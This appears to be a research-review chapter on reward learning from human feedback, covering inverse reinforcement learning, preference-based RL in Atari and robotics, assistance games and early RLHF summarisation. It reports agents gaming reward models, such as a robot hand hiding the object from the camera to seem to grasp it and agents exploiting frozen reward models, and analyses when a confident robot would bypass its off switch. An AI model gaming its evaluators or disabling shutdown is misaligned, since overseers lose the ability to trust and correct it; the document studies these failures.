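No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which modelling errors are tolerable. The answer depends on what the learned reward is for. If it only has to identify the best policy, the noisily rational model works whatever form the person's errors take, as long as the person takes every action occasionally and the best action most often. Drivers who take the slower route on 88 percent of trips because of a false belief don't meet that condition.

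If the learned reward must rank all policies correctly, the observer can be wrong only about how noisy the person is. If the observer assumes the person plans perfectly, no error in that assumption is acceptable by either standard.

Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small error in the discount, or in the observer's model of how the environment responds to actions, can leave the learned reward very far from the true one. In the commuter example, suppose the café's potential changes from 10 to −1,000. The walk to the café then has a reward of −901, and the walk from there to work has a reward of 1,010. The café route still earns 8 with a discount of 0.9, but with a discount of 0.89 it earns −2.1, and going straight to work becomes the better choice.

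These are worst cases, and rewards of −901 and 1,010 are implausibly extreme for a walk to work. Chan and colleagues averaged over a limited set of moderate rewards and found that approximately correct models often did well. An observer with a nearly correct model will therefore often infer a useful reward, but the demonstrations don't guarantee it, and any confidence has to come from outside knowledge about which rewards are plausible.

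### When the ambiguity matters

Most of the ambiguity is harmless if the learned reward is used only in the environment where it was learned. Skalse and Abate show that when the person is noisily rational, every reward that fits unlimited demonstrations ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. Demonstrations from a perfect planner guarantee only that the fitting rewards share the same best policies. Those rewards may differ on which policy is second best, which matters if training stops before it reaches the best. When outcomes are uncertain, error-free comparisons may not be enough to identify even the best policy.

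Reward functions that fit the same behaviour in one environment can lead to different choices in a new one. Suppose a bus is on time half the time, and a passenger prefers it to a taxi worth 3. The passenger may value an on-time bus at 6 and a late one at 2, for an average of 4. Values of −6 and 14 also average 4 and fit the same behaviour. If the bus company improves and 90 percent of buses arrive on time, the first set of values makes the bus worth 5.6 and the second makes it worth −4. If the first set is correct, a machine that had learned the second would now wrongly order a taxi. This particular failure requires a reward that depends on the outcome of an action, because a reward that depends only on the state and the action cannot assign different values to an on-time bus and a late one.

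Watching the passenger under both timetables would show which reward function is right. In *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove more generally that, for maximum-entropy behaviour, demonstrations in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant. The proof assumes we already know how the person plans, so it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

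Stronger optimisation causes problems even when the task stays the same. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, but in RLHF it has the same effect as halving the KL penalty's β, so a reward scale that the data doesn't determine can affect how far the policy moves from the reference model. The theorems also assume unlimited data about everything the policy might do. Annotators compare a limited number of responses, and many reward models that agree on those responses disagree on others. The ambiguity therefore matters more as training moves the policy further from the responses they compared.

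## A simulated backflip and Atari games: a reward model trained alongside the agent

Collecting comparisons throughout training is one way to keep them relevant as the policy changes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) did this for simulated robots and Atari games, using a neural network as the reward model. Most parts of their method were already several years old.

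### Approval keys and ranked runs

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes a method, TAMER, in which people train an agent by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval while it plays. TAMER fits a model that predicts how much approval each action would get, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up future approval, because a person judging a move has already considered where it leads. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The score-based methods cleared five lines or fewer by that point, although the best reached hundreds of thousands after thousands of games.

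TAMER requires a person to watch in real time, and their key presses always come slightly late. To account for this delay in a faster game, Knox and Stone spread the credit from each press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. They also suspected, but did not test, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so the same move earns less approval later.

Comparisons avoid some of these problems. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) was motivated by swarms of robots, where an expert can neither write a reward function nor demonstrate the behaviour. The algorithm shows the expert one complete run at a time and asks whether it is better than the best run so far. In two small simulations, with a program in place of the expert, it matched Abbeel and Ng's method after about 15 rankings. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*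 (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) also used a program to answer the questions, but had it compare pairs of short clips that start from the same situation. To find a useful question, the learner draws two policies that are plausible given the answers so far and looks for a situation in which they behave differently.

These were small problems. An agent that learns an Atari game with a neural network may need thousands of hours of play, which is too long for a person to watch while pressing keys.

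### Three processes at once

Christiano and colleagues run three processes side by side:

1. The agent acts in the simulation, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward that the current reward model predicts.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a person.
3. The reward model trains on the answers.

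The three processes run at the same time, so there are no separate rounds. The person can choose either clip, call it a tie, or answer "can't tell", and the system discards any pair marked "can't tell". The reward model gives a number to every moment, and the Bradley-Terry model compares the two clips' totals. The person doesn't say which moments in a clip were good, so the network has to learn this from many overlapping examples.

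Clip length is a compromise. A longer clip gives the reward model more information, but less per second of video. Very short clips save little time, because people need a moment to understand what they're looking at. In the robotics tasks, single frames would have required far more comparisons to reach the same performance.

Real people sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is much better, which the plain Bradley-Terry model treats as almost impossible. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10 percent of answers are random:

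predicted chance = 0.9 × Bradley-Terry chance + 0.05

Suppose one clip's total reward is 8 higher and the person picks the other. Under the plain model, that answer has a 0.03 percent chance, so the loss is 8 and the size of its gradient with respect to the reward difference is almost 1, the largest possible. With the adjustment, the answer has about a 5 percent chance. The loss is then 3 and the gradient is about 0.006, so one mistaken answer hardly changes the reward model.

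The reward model is an ensemble of three networks. Each trains on its own random resample of the comparisons, and the system rescales their outputs and averages them. To choose which pairs of clips to ask about, the system draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and keeps those on which the networks' predictions differ most. A pair is a good candidate if the three networks give the first clip a 90, 50 and 10 percent chance of winning, but not if all three give it 50 percent. In some of Christiano and colleagues' tasks, this method did worse than choosing pairs at random. They call it a crude substitute for asking the question with the most informative answer, which later robotics work attempted more directly.

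The questions become less frequent as training goes on. In the Atari games, the person first compares 500 pairs of clips from an untrained agent. The rate of questions then falls to half its initial value after 5 million frames and to a quarter after 15 million. This gives the agent a usable reward model early while leaving some questions for the behaviour it develops later. The Atari reward model trains on only the latest 3,000 answers, so that new ones carry enough weight.

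### Robots, games and a backflip

The first experiments tested whether agents could learn tasks that had a known reward function without access to that function. The people comparing clips were mostly contractors, who were given a sentence or two about each task and told to pick the clip "in which better things happen". They took three to five seconds per comparison.

In eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a two-legged robot walk, agents trained on 700 comparisons from people did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. People's answers were between half as useful and just as useful as answers from a program that knew the true reward, except with a four-legged robot called Ant, where people's answers were more useful. The instructions for Ant told people to prefer clips where it stood upright, which turned out to be a good hint. With 1,400 answers from the program,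 agents did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward function assigned reward to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, which makes learning easier. The results with people come from a single run per task, and a researcher answered the questions for two of the eight tasks.

The seven Atari games were harder. The researchers blacked out the score on the screen and collected 5,500 comparisons from contractors for each game. The agents improved a lot in most games, but they often did worse than agents trained on the score, and in Q\*bert they never got past the first level. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on comparisons beat the one trained on the score. An agent acting at random hardly ever overtakes a car, so the score gave it little to learn from, whereas the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking.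 Labelling a game took about five hours and cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

The second test was to teach behaviours that had no reward function. The one-legged Hopper robot learned to do backflips, landing upright and going straight into the next one, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in Enduro learned to stay level with the traffic from about 1,300. DeepMind's (2017) announcement suggests that a non-expert could teach the backflip in half an hour, but the researchers gave the feedback for all three behaviours themselves. The evidence for these results is video, because there was no true reward to measure them against.

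People can only judge what a clip shows them. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes another experiment, in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. More comparisons from that camera would have strengthened the mistake. The researchers added thick lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge.

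### Endless rallies

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time. In the most revealing test, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. Agents did badly, and in Pong some learned to avoid losing points but not to score. They returned the ball in extremely long rallies, repeating the same sequence of movements.

Careless or confused annotators can't have been the cause, because a program that knew the true score answered every question correctly. But the questions were about clips of an untrained agent, which constantly misses the ball and rarely gets it past the opponent, so the clips presumably contained many lost points and few won ones. Under a reward model that has learned only that losing points is bad, an endless rally is the best possible result. Once an agent can return the ball, some of its rallies end in a won point, and new comparisons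 can teach the reward model that winning a point is better than continuing the rally.

This is a simple case of distribution shift, and Christiano and colleagues conclude that feedback generally has to continue during training.

### Starting from demonstrations

In some games an untrained agent never scores, so almost every pair of clips is a tie. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found that comparisons alone led to no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which both require a lot of exploration. They added demonstrations from an expert game tester, who recorded three to nine episodes of each of nine games.

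The agent first learns to imitate the demonstrations, and the first comparisons use clips of this imitator. The system then alternates 500 times between training the agent for 100,000 steps and refitting the reward model. It keeps every comparison, and a full run uses 6,800 of them, mostly answered by a program with access to the game score. In one version, the system also pairs early clips of the agent with clips from the demonstrations and automatically marks the demonstration as better, much as inverse reinforcement learning does.

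With about 1,000 comparisons, the combination already beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. The table gives average scores for full runs with the automatic labels. The last column gives scores for agents that started from the same demonstrations but trained on the game's own score.

| Game | Demonstrator | Learned reward | Game's own score |
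|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

So the agents could outperform a weak demonstrator, like the one who usually lost at Pong, but they performed well below the expert in the games that depended most on demonstrations. Error-free comparisons had a drawback in Seaquest, where the agent has to collect divers and bring its submarine to the surface. The program's answers didn't reflect how much more this was worth than shooting fish, and the agent never learned to surface.

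Ibarz and colleagues also ran experiments with contractors, whose answers arrived about every six hours. Their feedback worked about as well as the program's in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Between 5 and 10 percent of their answers were wrong, which mattered mainly in Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors' attempts to be helpful caused a larger problem. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips where the character died, although the game's score doesn't penalise dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring. The agent could then sometimes benefit from dropping the ball on purpose, because the restart offered an easy hit.

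### Finished reward models and new agents

Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. No game improved significantly, although one would expect a fixed reward to be easier to learn from than one that keeps changing. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the results were much worse. The agents severely overoptimised the reward model, so the score it gave them kept rising while their game score collapsed.

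Timing is one source of loopholes. Comparisons of clips show roughly how much reward a stretch of play should get, but not exactly when the reward should arrive. Suppose the reward model gives reward slightly early, as the character approaches a treasure. An agent could then collect reward repeatedly by stepping towards the treasure and back. In runs where the reward model kept learning, new comparisons could correct such behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the game score drop temporarily in these runs while the model's reward rose, but they saw lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models.

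McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) devoted a study to this test, *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They call the agent that trains alongside the reward model the sampler, and an agent that trains from scratch on the finished model a relearner. A program answered the comparisons, making errors at the rate the Bradley-Terry model predicts, so the model of the annotator was exactly right.

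In one experiment, McKinney and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot, HalfCheetah, to run forwards. Every reward model got 2,000 comparisons, but the sampler's total training time varied, from 1 million to 8 million steps in the examples they examine most closely. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and then five relearners on each, for a total of 50 relearners. Longer sampler training made the samplers better but the relearners worse. They report average returns, not a failure rate, so the result is a trend across settings.

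Their explanation is that a good sampler produces mostly good clips. With 8 million steps, nearly all the comparisons were between one fast run and another, while with 1 million they covered the whole range from bad to good. Comparing fast runs can teach a reward model to rank good runs finely, but gives it little information about falling over or about how to get from a stumble to a run. The sampler no longer needs that information, because it learned those things from earlier versions of the reward model. But a relearner begins by flailing, and the finished model's rewards for flailing are close to guesswork. McKinney and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and they found no such effect on a small grid with a single goal.

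The original Atari system might make the problem worse, because by the end of a run with 5,500 comparisons it has dropped the first 2,500, including every clip of the untrained agent. But keeping old comparisons doesn't fully solve the problem, since Ibarz and colleagues kept them all and still found loopholes in three games.

McKinney and colleagues' other main experiment used a 20-by-20 grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. Over 20 repetitions with a single network as the reward model, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. The samplers had spent nearly all their time inside, so few comparisons involved the outside room, and the network arbitrarily gave some squares there high rewards. The sampler could do well without ever finding those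 squares, but the relearner's policy came from an exact calculation over the whole grid, which always finds them.

With an ensemble of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, though the samplers hardly changed. Averaging removes most accidental peaks. If one network gives an outside square a reward of 12 and the other four give it 0, the average is 2.4, well below the 10 for an inside square. Ibarz and colleagues used a single network, so an ensemble might have closed some of their loopholes too. However, McKinney and colleagues warn that what helps in small experiments may not help in large ones, and averaging doesn't remove an error that all the networks share.

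This matters little to someone who only wants the sampler, since they can keep the policy and discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues argue that such a method learns a policy, with the reward model as a training aid, and shouldn't count as learning a reward function. The usual case for learning rewards assumes that they can be reused. Arora and Doshi write that another agent with the same environment and goals may use a learned reward as it is. The relearners had the same environment and goals and, in the HalfCheetah experiment, even the same learning algorithm, yet they often did badly.

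### Updating an existing reward model

Later research has looked more at how to update a reward model without damaging it. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) start with a robot that already performs a task and use a few new comparisons to adjust its style. They found that recent methods overfit the reward model to the new comparisons, and the robot can no longer do the original task. The new comparisons cover a narrow range of behaviour, and the reward model becomes unreliable outside it, which is similar to what McKinney and colleagues suspected in HalfCheetah. *FLoRA* addresses this by putting the adjustment into a small set of added parameters.

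A reward model can also fail to change during fine-tuning. *Residual Reward Models*, a 2025 robotics paper, tests fitting a reward model to demonstrations and then fine-tuning it on comparisons. Performance levelled off early because the reward model's gradient fell to almost zero when training switched from demonstrations to comparisons. The paper's alternative keeps the demonstration-based reward fixed and trains a separate correction to add to it.

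Systems still differ in whether people keep giving feedback throughout training. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) describes a drone system that retrains the reward model whenever new comparisons arrive, as the backflip system did. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) converts real-time scores like TAMER's into comparisons, fits a reward model for each evaluator and combines the models by vote. The combined model keeps training the agent after the evaluators leave, so nobody can give a low score if the agent later finds a loophole.

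Continued feedback may not undo the damage either. When Wolf and colleagues repeatedly refitted the reward model for a language model, some runs that had strongly overoptimised did not recover in later rounds. Whether they recovered depended on how each round's policy was initialised.

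## Robots that combine demonstrations with questions

Ibarz and colleagues used thousands of comparisons to improve on a few demonstrations of each Atari game. Someone teaching a robot arm in a kitchen might be willing to give only a demonstration or two and answer perhaps twenty questions. Robotics researchers have therefore tried to learn more from each answer. They mostly return to the simple kind of reward function used in the highway experiment, a weighted sum of known features, and have the robot track which weights are still plausible.

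### A probability for every reward function

Because many reward functions fit the same demonstrations, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), gave every candidate a probability instead of picking one. They used Bayes' rule:

P(reward | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | reward) × P(reward)

The last factor is the prior, the probability of a reward before any demonstrations. It can include outside knowledge, such as that most situations have a reward near zero and a few goals have a large one. The other factor comes from a noisily rational model of the demonstrator, so a clumsy demonstration makes the true reward less probable without ruling it out.

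Ramachandran and Amir also proved that a robot that must choose one policy does best, on average, by following the best policy for the average of the candidate rewards. This assumes the robot learns nothing more. If it can ask questions, the disagreement between the candidates also matters, because the robot can use it to choose what to ask about.

The same rule handles the answers. Suppose a robot arm has to reach past a block, and two candidate rewards start at 50 percent each. The cautious reward puts more weight on staying clear of the block, and the direct reward puts more on getting to the goal. The robot shows a person two trajectories, meaning complete movements from start to finish. Trajectory A swings wide around the block and B passes close to it. Under the cautious reward, A is worth 2 more than B, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the person picks A with 88 percent probability.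 Under the direct reward, A is worth 1 less, and the prediction is 27 percent. The person picks A:

- cautious: 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44
- direct: 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.135

Dividing each by their sum, 0.575, gives the cautious reward a probability of about 77 percent and the direct reward about 23 percent. If the person had picked B, the cautious reward would have dropped to 14 percent. A real robot has infinitely many possible weights, so it works with a large random sample of them.

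### Choosing what to ask

Christiano and colleagues chose clips on which three networks disagreed. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues had the system generate the trajectories itself. It looks for the pair of trajectories for which a person's answer should eliminate as much as possible of the remaining probability over possible reward functions, a rule called volume removal. In a driving simulator, this method found the intended reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't generate new trajectories.

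Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, have the robot learn from demonstrations before it asks questions. The demonstrations set the starting probabilities, and each answer then updates them as in the example. In three simulated tasks, one demonstration and 10 questions identified the weights as well as 20 to 35 questions alone. On a simulated robot arm, however, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, which Palan and colleagues attribute to the quality of the demonstrations. Several poor demonstrations can lead the robot to assign fairly high probability to the wrong weights, and it then needs more questions to correct the error.

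Volume removal has an odd flaw. It favours questions whose answer the robot can't predict, and nothing is harder to predict than a choice between two identical trajectories. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, prove that such a question gets the best possible score. They give the example of a car that needs to know how fast to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour, and asks whether the passenger would prefer 24.9 or 25.1. Their alternative is to maximise

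information gain = uncertainty about the answer before asking − uncertainty that would remain if the reward were known

Both terms are entropies measured in bits, and an even chance between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit. For two identical trajectories, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. In the block example, the terms are about 0.98 and 0.69, so the gain is roughly 0.3 bits. The gain rises to 0.86 bits if someone with the cautious reward would answer A 98 percent of the time and someone with the direct reward only 2 percent of the time. Such questions are also easy for people, because one option stands out whichever reward they have. In tests with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on a real arm, participants found these questions easier to answer than those from volume removal.

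Bıyık and colleagues also use information gain to decide when the robot should stop asking questions. They assign each question a burden, such as the person's time, and the robot stops when no question's information gain outweighs its burden. They also prove that demonstrations should come before questions, because a demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, but the robot can choose better questions once it has seen one.

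### Fifteen people and a robot arm

Palan and colleagues tested the combination on a real robot arm with seven joints. The arm had to bring its hand close to a goal while avoiding a block and staying low over the table. Fifteen people new to the system each trained it in two ways, one using five demonstrations and the other using one demonstration and 15 questions. They gave the demonstrations by steering the arm from a keyboard. The researchers chose these amounts because they worked about equally well for a simulated teacher. The researchers then trained a policy on each learned reward and showed participants three runs of each policy on the real arm, in a scene different from the training scene.

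Participants preferred the robot trained with questions, both for how well it did the task and as a system they would use again. If people had no real preference, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 2 percent of the time. The robots trained on demonstrations alone often didn't reach for the goal. Their learned rewards put too much weight on avoiding the block. This did no harm in the training scene, but in one test scene, where the block was closer to the robot, the penalty for going near it outweighed the reward for reaching the goal.

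Many participants struggled with the keyboard, so the study partly measures how hard it is to demonstrate with one. But they didn't find the system with questions any easier to use. Each question took about 45 seconds to compute, and one person found it hard to tell what the trajectories were meant to compare. The study had no group that used questions alone, so the evidence that a demonstration reduces the number of questions needed comes only from simulation.

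Questions also let people express how they want a robot to behave when that differs from how they behave themselves, an advantage that better controls wouldn't remove. Bıyık and colleagues cite research by Basu and others suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. Even a flawless record of their driving would therefore give the wrong reward for the car.

### Correcting the robot by hand

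A person standing next to a robot can object more quickly by pushing it. Conventional controllers treat a push as a disturbance, so the arm gives way and then returns to its planned path, and the person has to keep pushing. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues treat the push as evidence that the reward is wrong. If a robot is carrying a mug high above a table and someone presses its hand down, the robot should keep the mug low for the rest of the trip.

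The robot first works out what path the person seems to want, by bending its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push. It then updates its weights:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

Here α sets the step size. If the planned path has an average height of 0.6, the corrected one 0.4 and α is 0.5, the weight on height falls by 0.1. The robot then replans with the new weights and continues. This update has the same form as Ziebart and colleagues', with a corrected path in place of the expert's averages, but it happens within seconds. To be fast enough, the robot keeps only its best estimate of the weights instead of a probability distribution over them, so it can't tell which questions would be worth asking.

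Ten people with technical backgrounds tried this on three tasks: keeping a cup upright, keeping it close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. They pushed less hard and for less time than with a conventional controller, and the robot came closer to the intended behaviour. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well the robot understood them at 5.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the conventional controller, but they didn't find it more predictable. The researchers had told participants what behaviour to aim for, and the robot considered only two features, its speed and the one that needed correcting. In a real kitchen, it would have to work out which of many features a push was meant to correct.

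Pushes are imprecise, so a person who pushes the robot's arm to lower a cup may also tilt it. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, extend the method to reduce what the robot learns from such unintended changes. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) combines all three kinds of feedback. It points out that earlier combinations had to either know in advance which tasks a person might have in mind or run reinforcement learning to find the best trajectory, both of which are awkward for a robot that has to learn during the interaction.

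### When no candidate fits

All these methods assume that the right reward is among the candidates. If it isn't, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among the wrong ones. Suppose the person with the robot arm cares about something that neither candidate includes, such as how noisy the arm is, and picks A in 14 of 20 questions like the one above. The cautious reward ends up with a probability of 99.7 percent because the direct reward fits these answers worse. But if the cautious reward were right, we would expect the person to pick A about 18 times, and the chance of 14 or fewer would be only about 3 percent.

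Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot check whether any of the reward functions it is considering can explain a person's input. Models that treat people as noisy include a number, β, for how closely behaviour follows the reward. Engineers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it along with the reward's weights. If β is low for every candidate reward, the robot concludes that none of them explains the input well.

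When a person pushes the robot, it compares their effort with the least effort that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Suppose height is the only known feature. A person who lowers the cup uses little more force than necessary, so β is high. If they instead twist the robot's hand to level the cup, its height also changes slightly, but they use far more force than that change needed, so β is low and the robot changes its weights very little.

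Twelve people tested this on a real robot arm. When they corrected a feature the robot could represent, it learned as well as a robot with a fixed β. When they corrected a feature it couldn't represent, it stayed closer to the intended behaviour than the fixed-β robot did, and participants reported fewer unwanted changes. It still didn't learn what they wanted, because it lacked the feature they were correcting.

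The check can also fail to detect a missing feature. In another test, people moved a cup while keeping it away from their body, but the robot had no feature for distance from the body. From one starting position, some of their paths also stayed clear of a laptop, which the robot did have a feature for. From one such path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop. Adding other people's paths, which ignored the laptop, lowered that confidence. Bobu and colleagues say that missing features are harder to detect with more flexible reward functions, since some candidate can nearly always explain a single demonstration. A low β may also mean that the model of the person is wrong and the list of rewards is fine.

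### Why an uncertain robot has reason to ask

In the methods described so far, engineers decided that the robot should ask questions and respond to pushes. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a setting in which this behaviour follows from the robot's own goal. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. Later papers call this an assistance game. Information about the reward is valuable to the robot because it has to maximise a reward it doesn't know.

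The person also has reason to act differently than in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, where the demonstrator does the task as if alone. The paper proves that this is not generally the best strategy for the pair. Suppose someone wants the cup kept away from their body and doesn't care about the laptop. If the robot is considering both features, a path that avoids both leaves it unclear whether the laptop matters. Deliberately passing over the laptop shows that it doesn't, even if the path is a little longer. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve such games. In its solutions, the person teaches in this way and the robot interprets the actions as teaching.

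*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies the idea to shutting a robot down. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Suppose the robot estimates a 60 percent chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows the action's value and stops it when it is harmful, proposing it is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does best by letting the person decide, because the person switches it off only when the action would do harm.

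But people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly one time in five, waiting is worth 4, which is still better than the 2 from acting at once. If the robot is instead 95 percent sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting for the same person is worth only 7.5, so the robot has reason to bypass the switch. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, waiting is better only if the person's error rate is below the robot's estimate of the chance that the action is bad. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot facing a fully rational person never disables the switch, but that with a less rational person, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

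This is harmless if the robot's 95 percent confidence is accurate, since it would then be right more often than the person. It becomes a problem when the robot is confident but wrong. The arm that reached 99.7 percent confidence in a reward that ignored noise would calculate that another question had almost no value, and it would treat a person's objections as mistakes. A wrong model of how people make mistakes can have the same effect.

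Several proposals make misplaced confidence less likely. Bobu and colleagues' check can lower the robot's confidence when nothing on its list explains what people do. Malik and colleagues' method no longer requires the person to be perfectly rational, which allows more realistic models. The signalling paper recommends against machine-learning models that ignore uncertainty, and leaves open whether designers can choose priors that favour deferring to people. But the laptop test shows that a robot can still be confidently wrong without any warning sign, so a designer who wants the off switch to work even then can't rely on the robot's calculation to keep it working.

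### Building houses in Minecraft

For years researchers solved assistance games only in tiny worlds, usually with about ten possible rewards or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used a simplified version of the building game Minecraft. A person has a plan for one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, and an assistant that can't see the plan helps build it. Each correct block earns the pair +1 and each wrong one −1.

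An assistant trained with PPO, an ordinary reinforcement learning method, learned to build almost nothing because it mostly placed wrong blocks when it didn't yet know the person's plan. AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from acting on the guess. It uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, then searches through possible moves using those predictions to choose an action.

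Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant with a simulated person, which they built from a planning algorithm and 18 recorded sessions with five people. They compared the assistant with one that predicts and copies what a builder would do, both before and after supervised fine-tuning on an expert helper's actions. The table shows averages with the simulated person on houses outside the training set.

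| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Copies a builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned on an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with its help than when building alone. AssistanceZero learned from corrections without any special rule for them. If it built a wall too high and the person broke one or two blocks, it removed the rest of the extra layer.

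The experiment doesn't test the objection about missing rewards, because the plan was always a house and the assistant's network could represent any arrangement of blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare their method with full RLHF, which would have required annotators to judge single moves, such as a step to the left. They sketch a version for chat assistants, in which one language model plays a user with a hidden task and another judges whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would benefit from asking clarifying questions, and it would get no reward for fooling the simulated user if the judge noticed.

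Two papers from July 2026 address how much computation it takes to find good strategies. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives a method that is fast enough to use while the robot is running, and exact for problems where a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person and an assistant who play many rounds together, where only the person sees the state of the world. Their algorithms guarantee the pair about 63 percent (1 − 1/e) of the best joint strategy's total reward, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as the number of rounds to the power 3/4. The shortfall per round therefore roughly halves when the number of rounds grows sixteenfold. They also prove that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable in the worst case. An assistant may do better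 on highly structured problems, such as building houses, where a few blocks reveal much of the plan.

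## Summaries of Reddit posts: what noisy comparisons measure

Researchers can check people's answers against a known reward in an Atari game or a robot simulator, but for a summary of a Reddit post they have only people's opinions. OpenAI ran two projects on summaries a year apart, with several of the same researchers and a similar number of labels, and got very different results.

### Annotators who rewarded copying

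In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started from GPT-2, an early language model. For simple style tasks, they used about 5,000 judgements to train it to continue book excerpts in a happier or more vivid way. Annotators preferred the results to the original model's at least 86 percent of the time.

The team used 60,000 labels for summaries. For each label, an annotator hired through the company Scale AI picked the best of four summaries. The labels arrived throughout training, as in the backflip system, and the team refitted the reward model 19 times.

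Annotators preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to the ones the posters had written themselves 96 percent of the time. But the model had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time for news articles. Annotators liked summaries that simply copied the first three sentences slightly better than the model's.

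Ziegler and colleagues instructed annotators to penalise made-up information but didn't mention copying. Copied sentences are usually true. When the researchers checked 30 of the model's Reddit summaries, 26 were accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. So the annotators were partly rewarding what the researchers had asked for. That doesn't explain why they so strongly preferred copied text to human-written summaries. The researchers suspect that some annotators used copying as a test of accuracy because it let them work faster. Labels were collected during training, so by the time a quality check exposed a poor annotator, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers.

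### Batches and closer supervision

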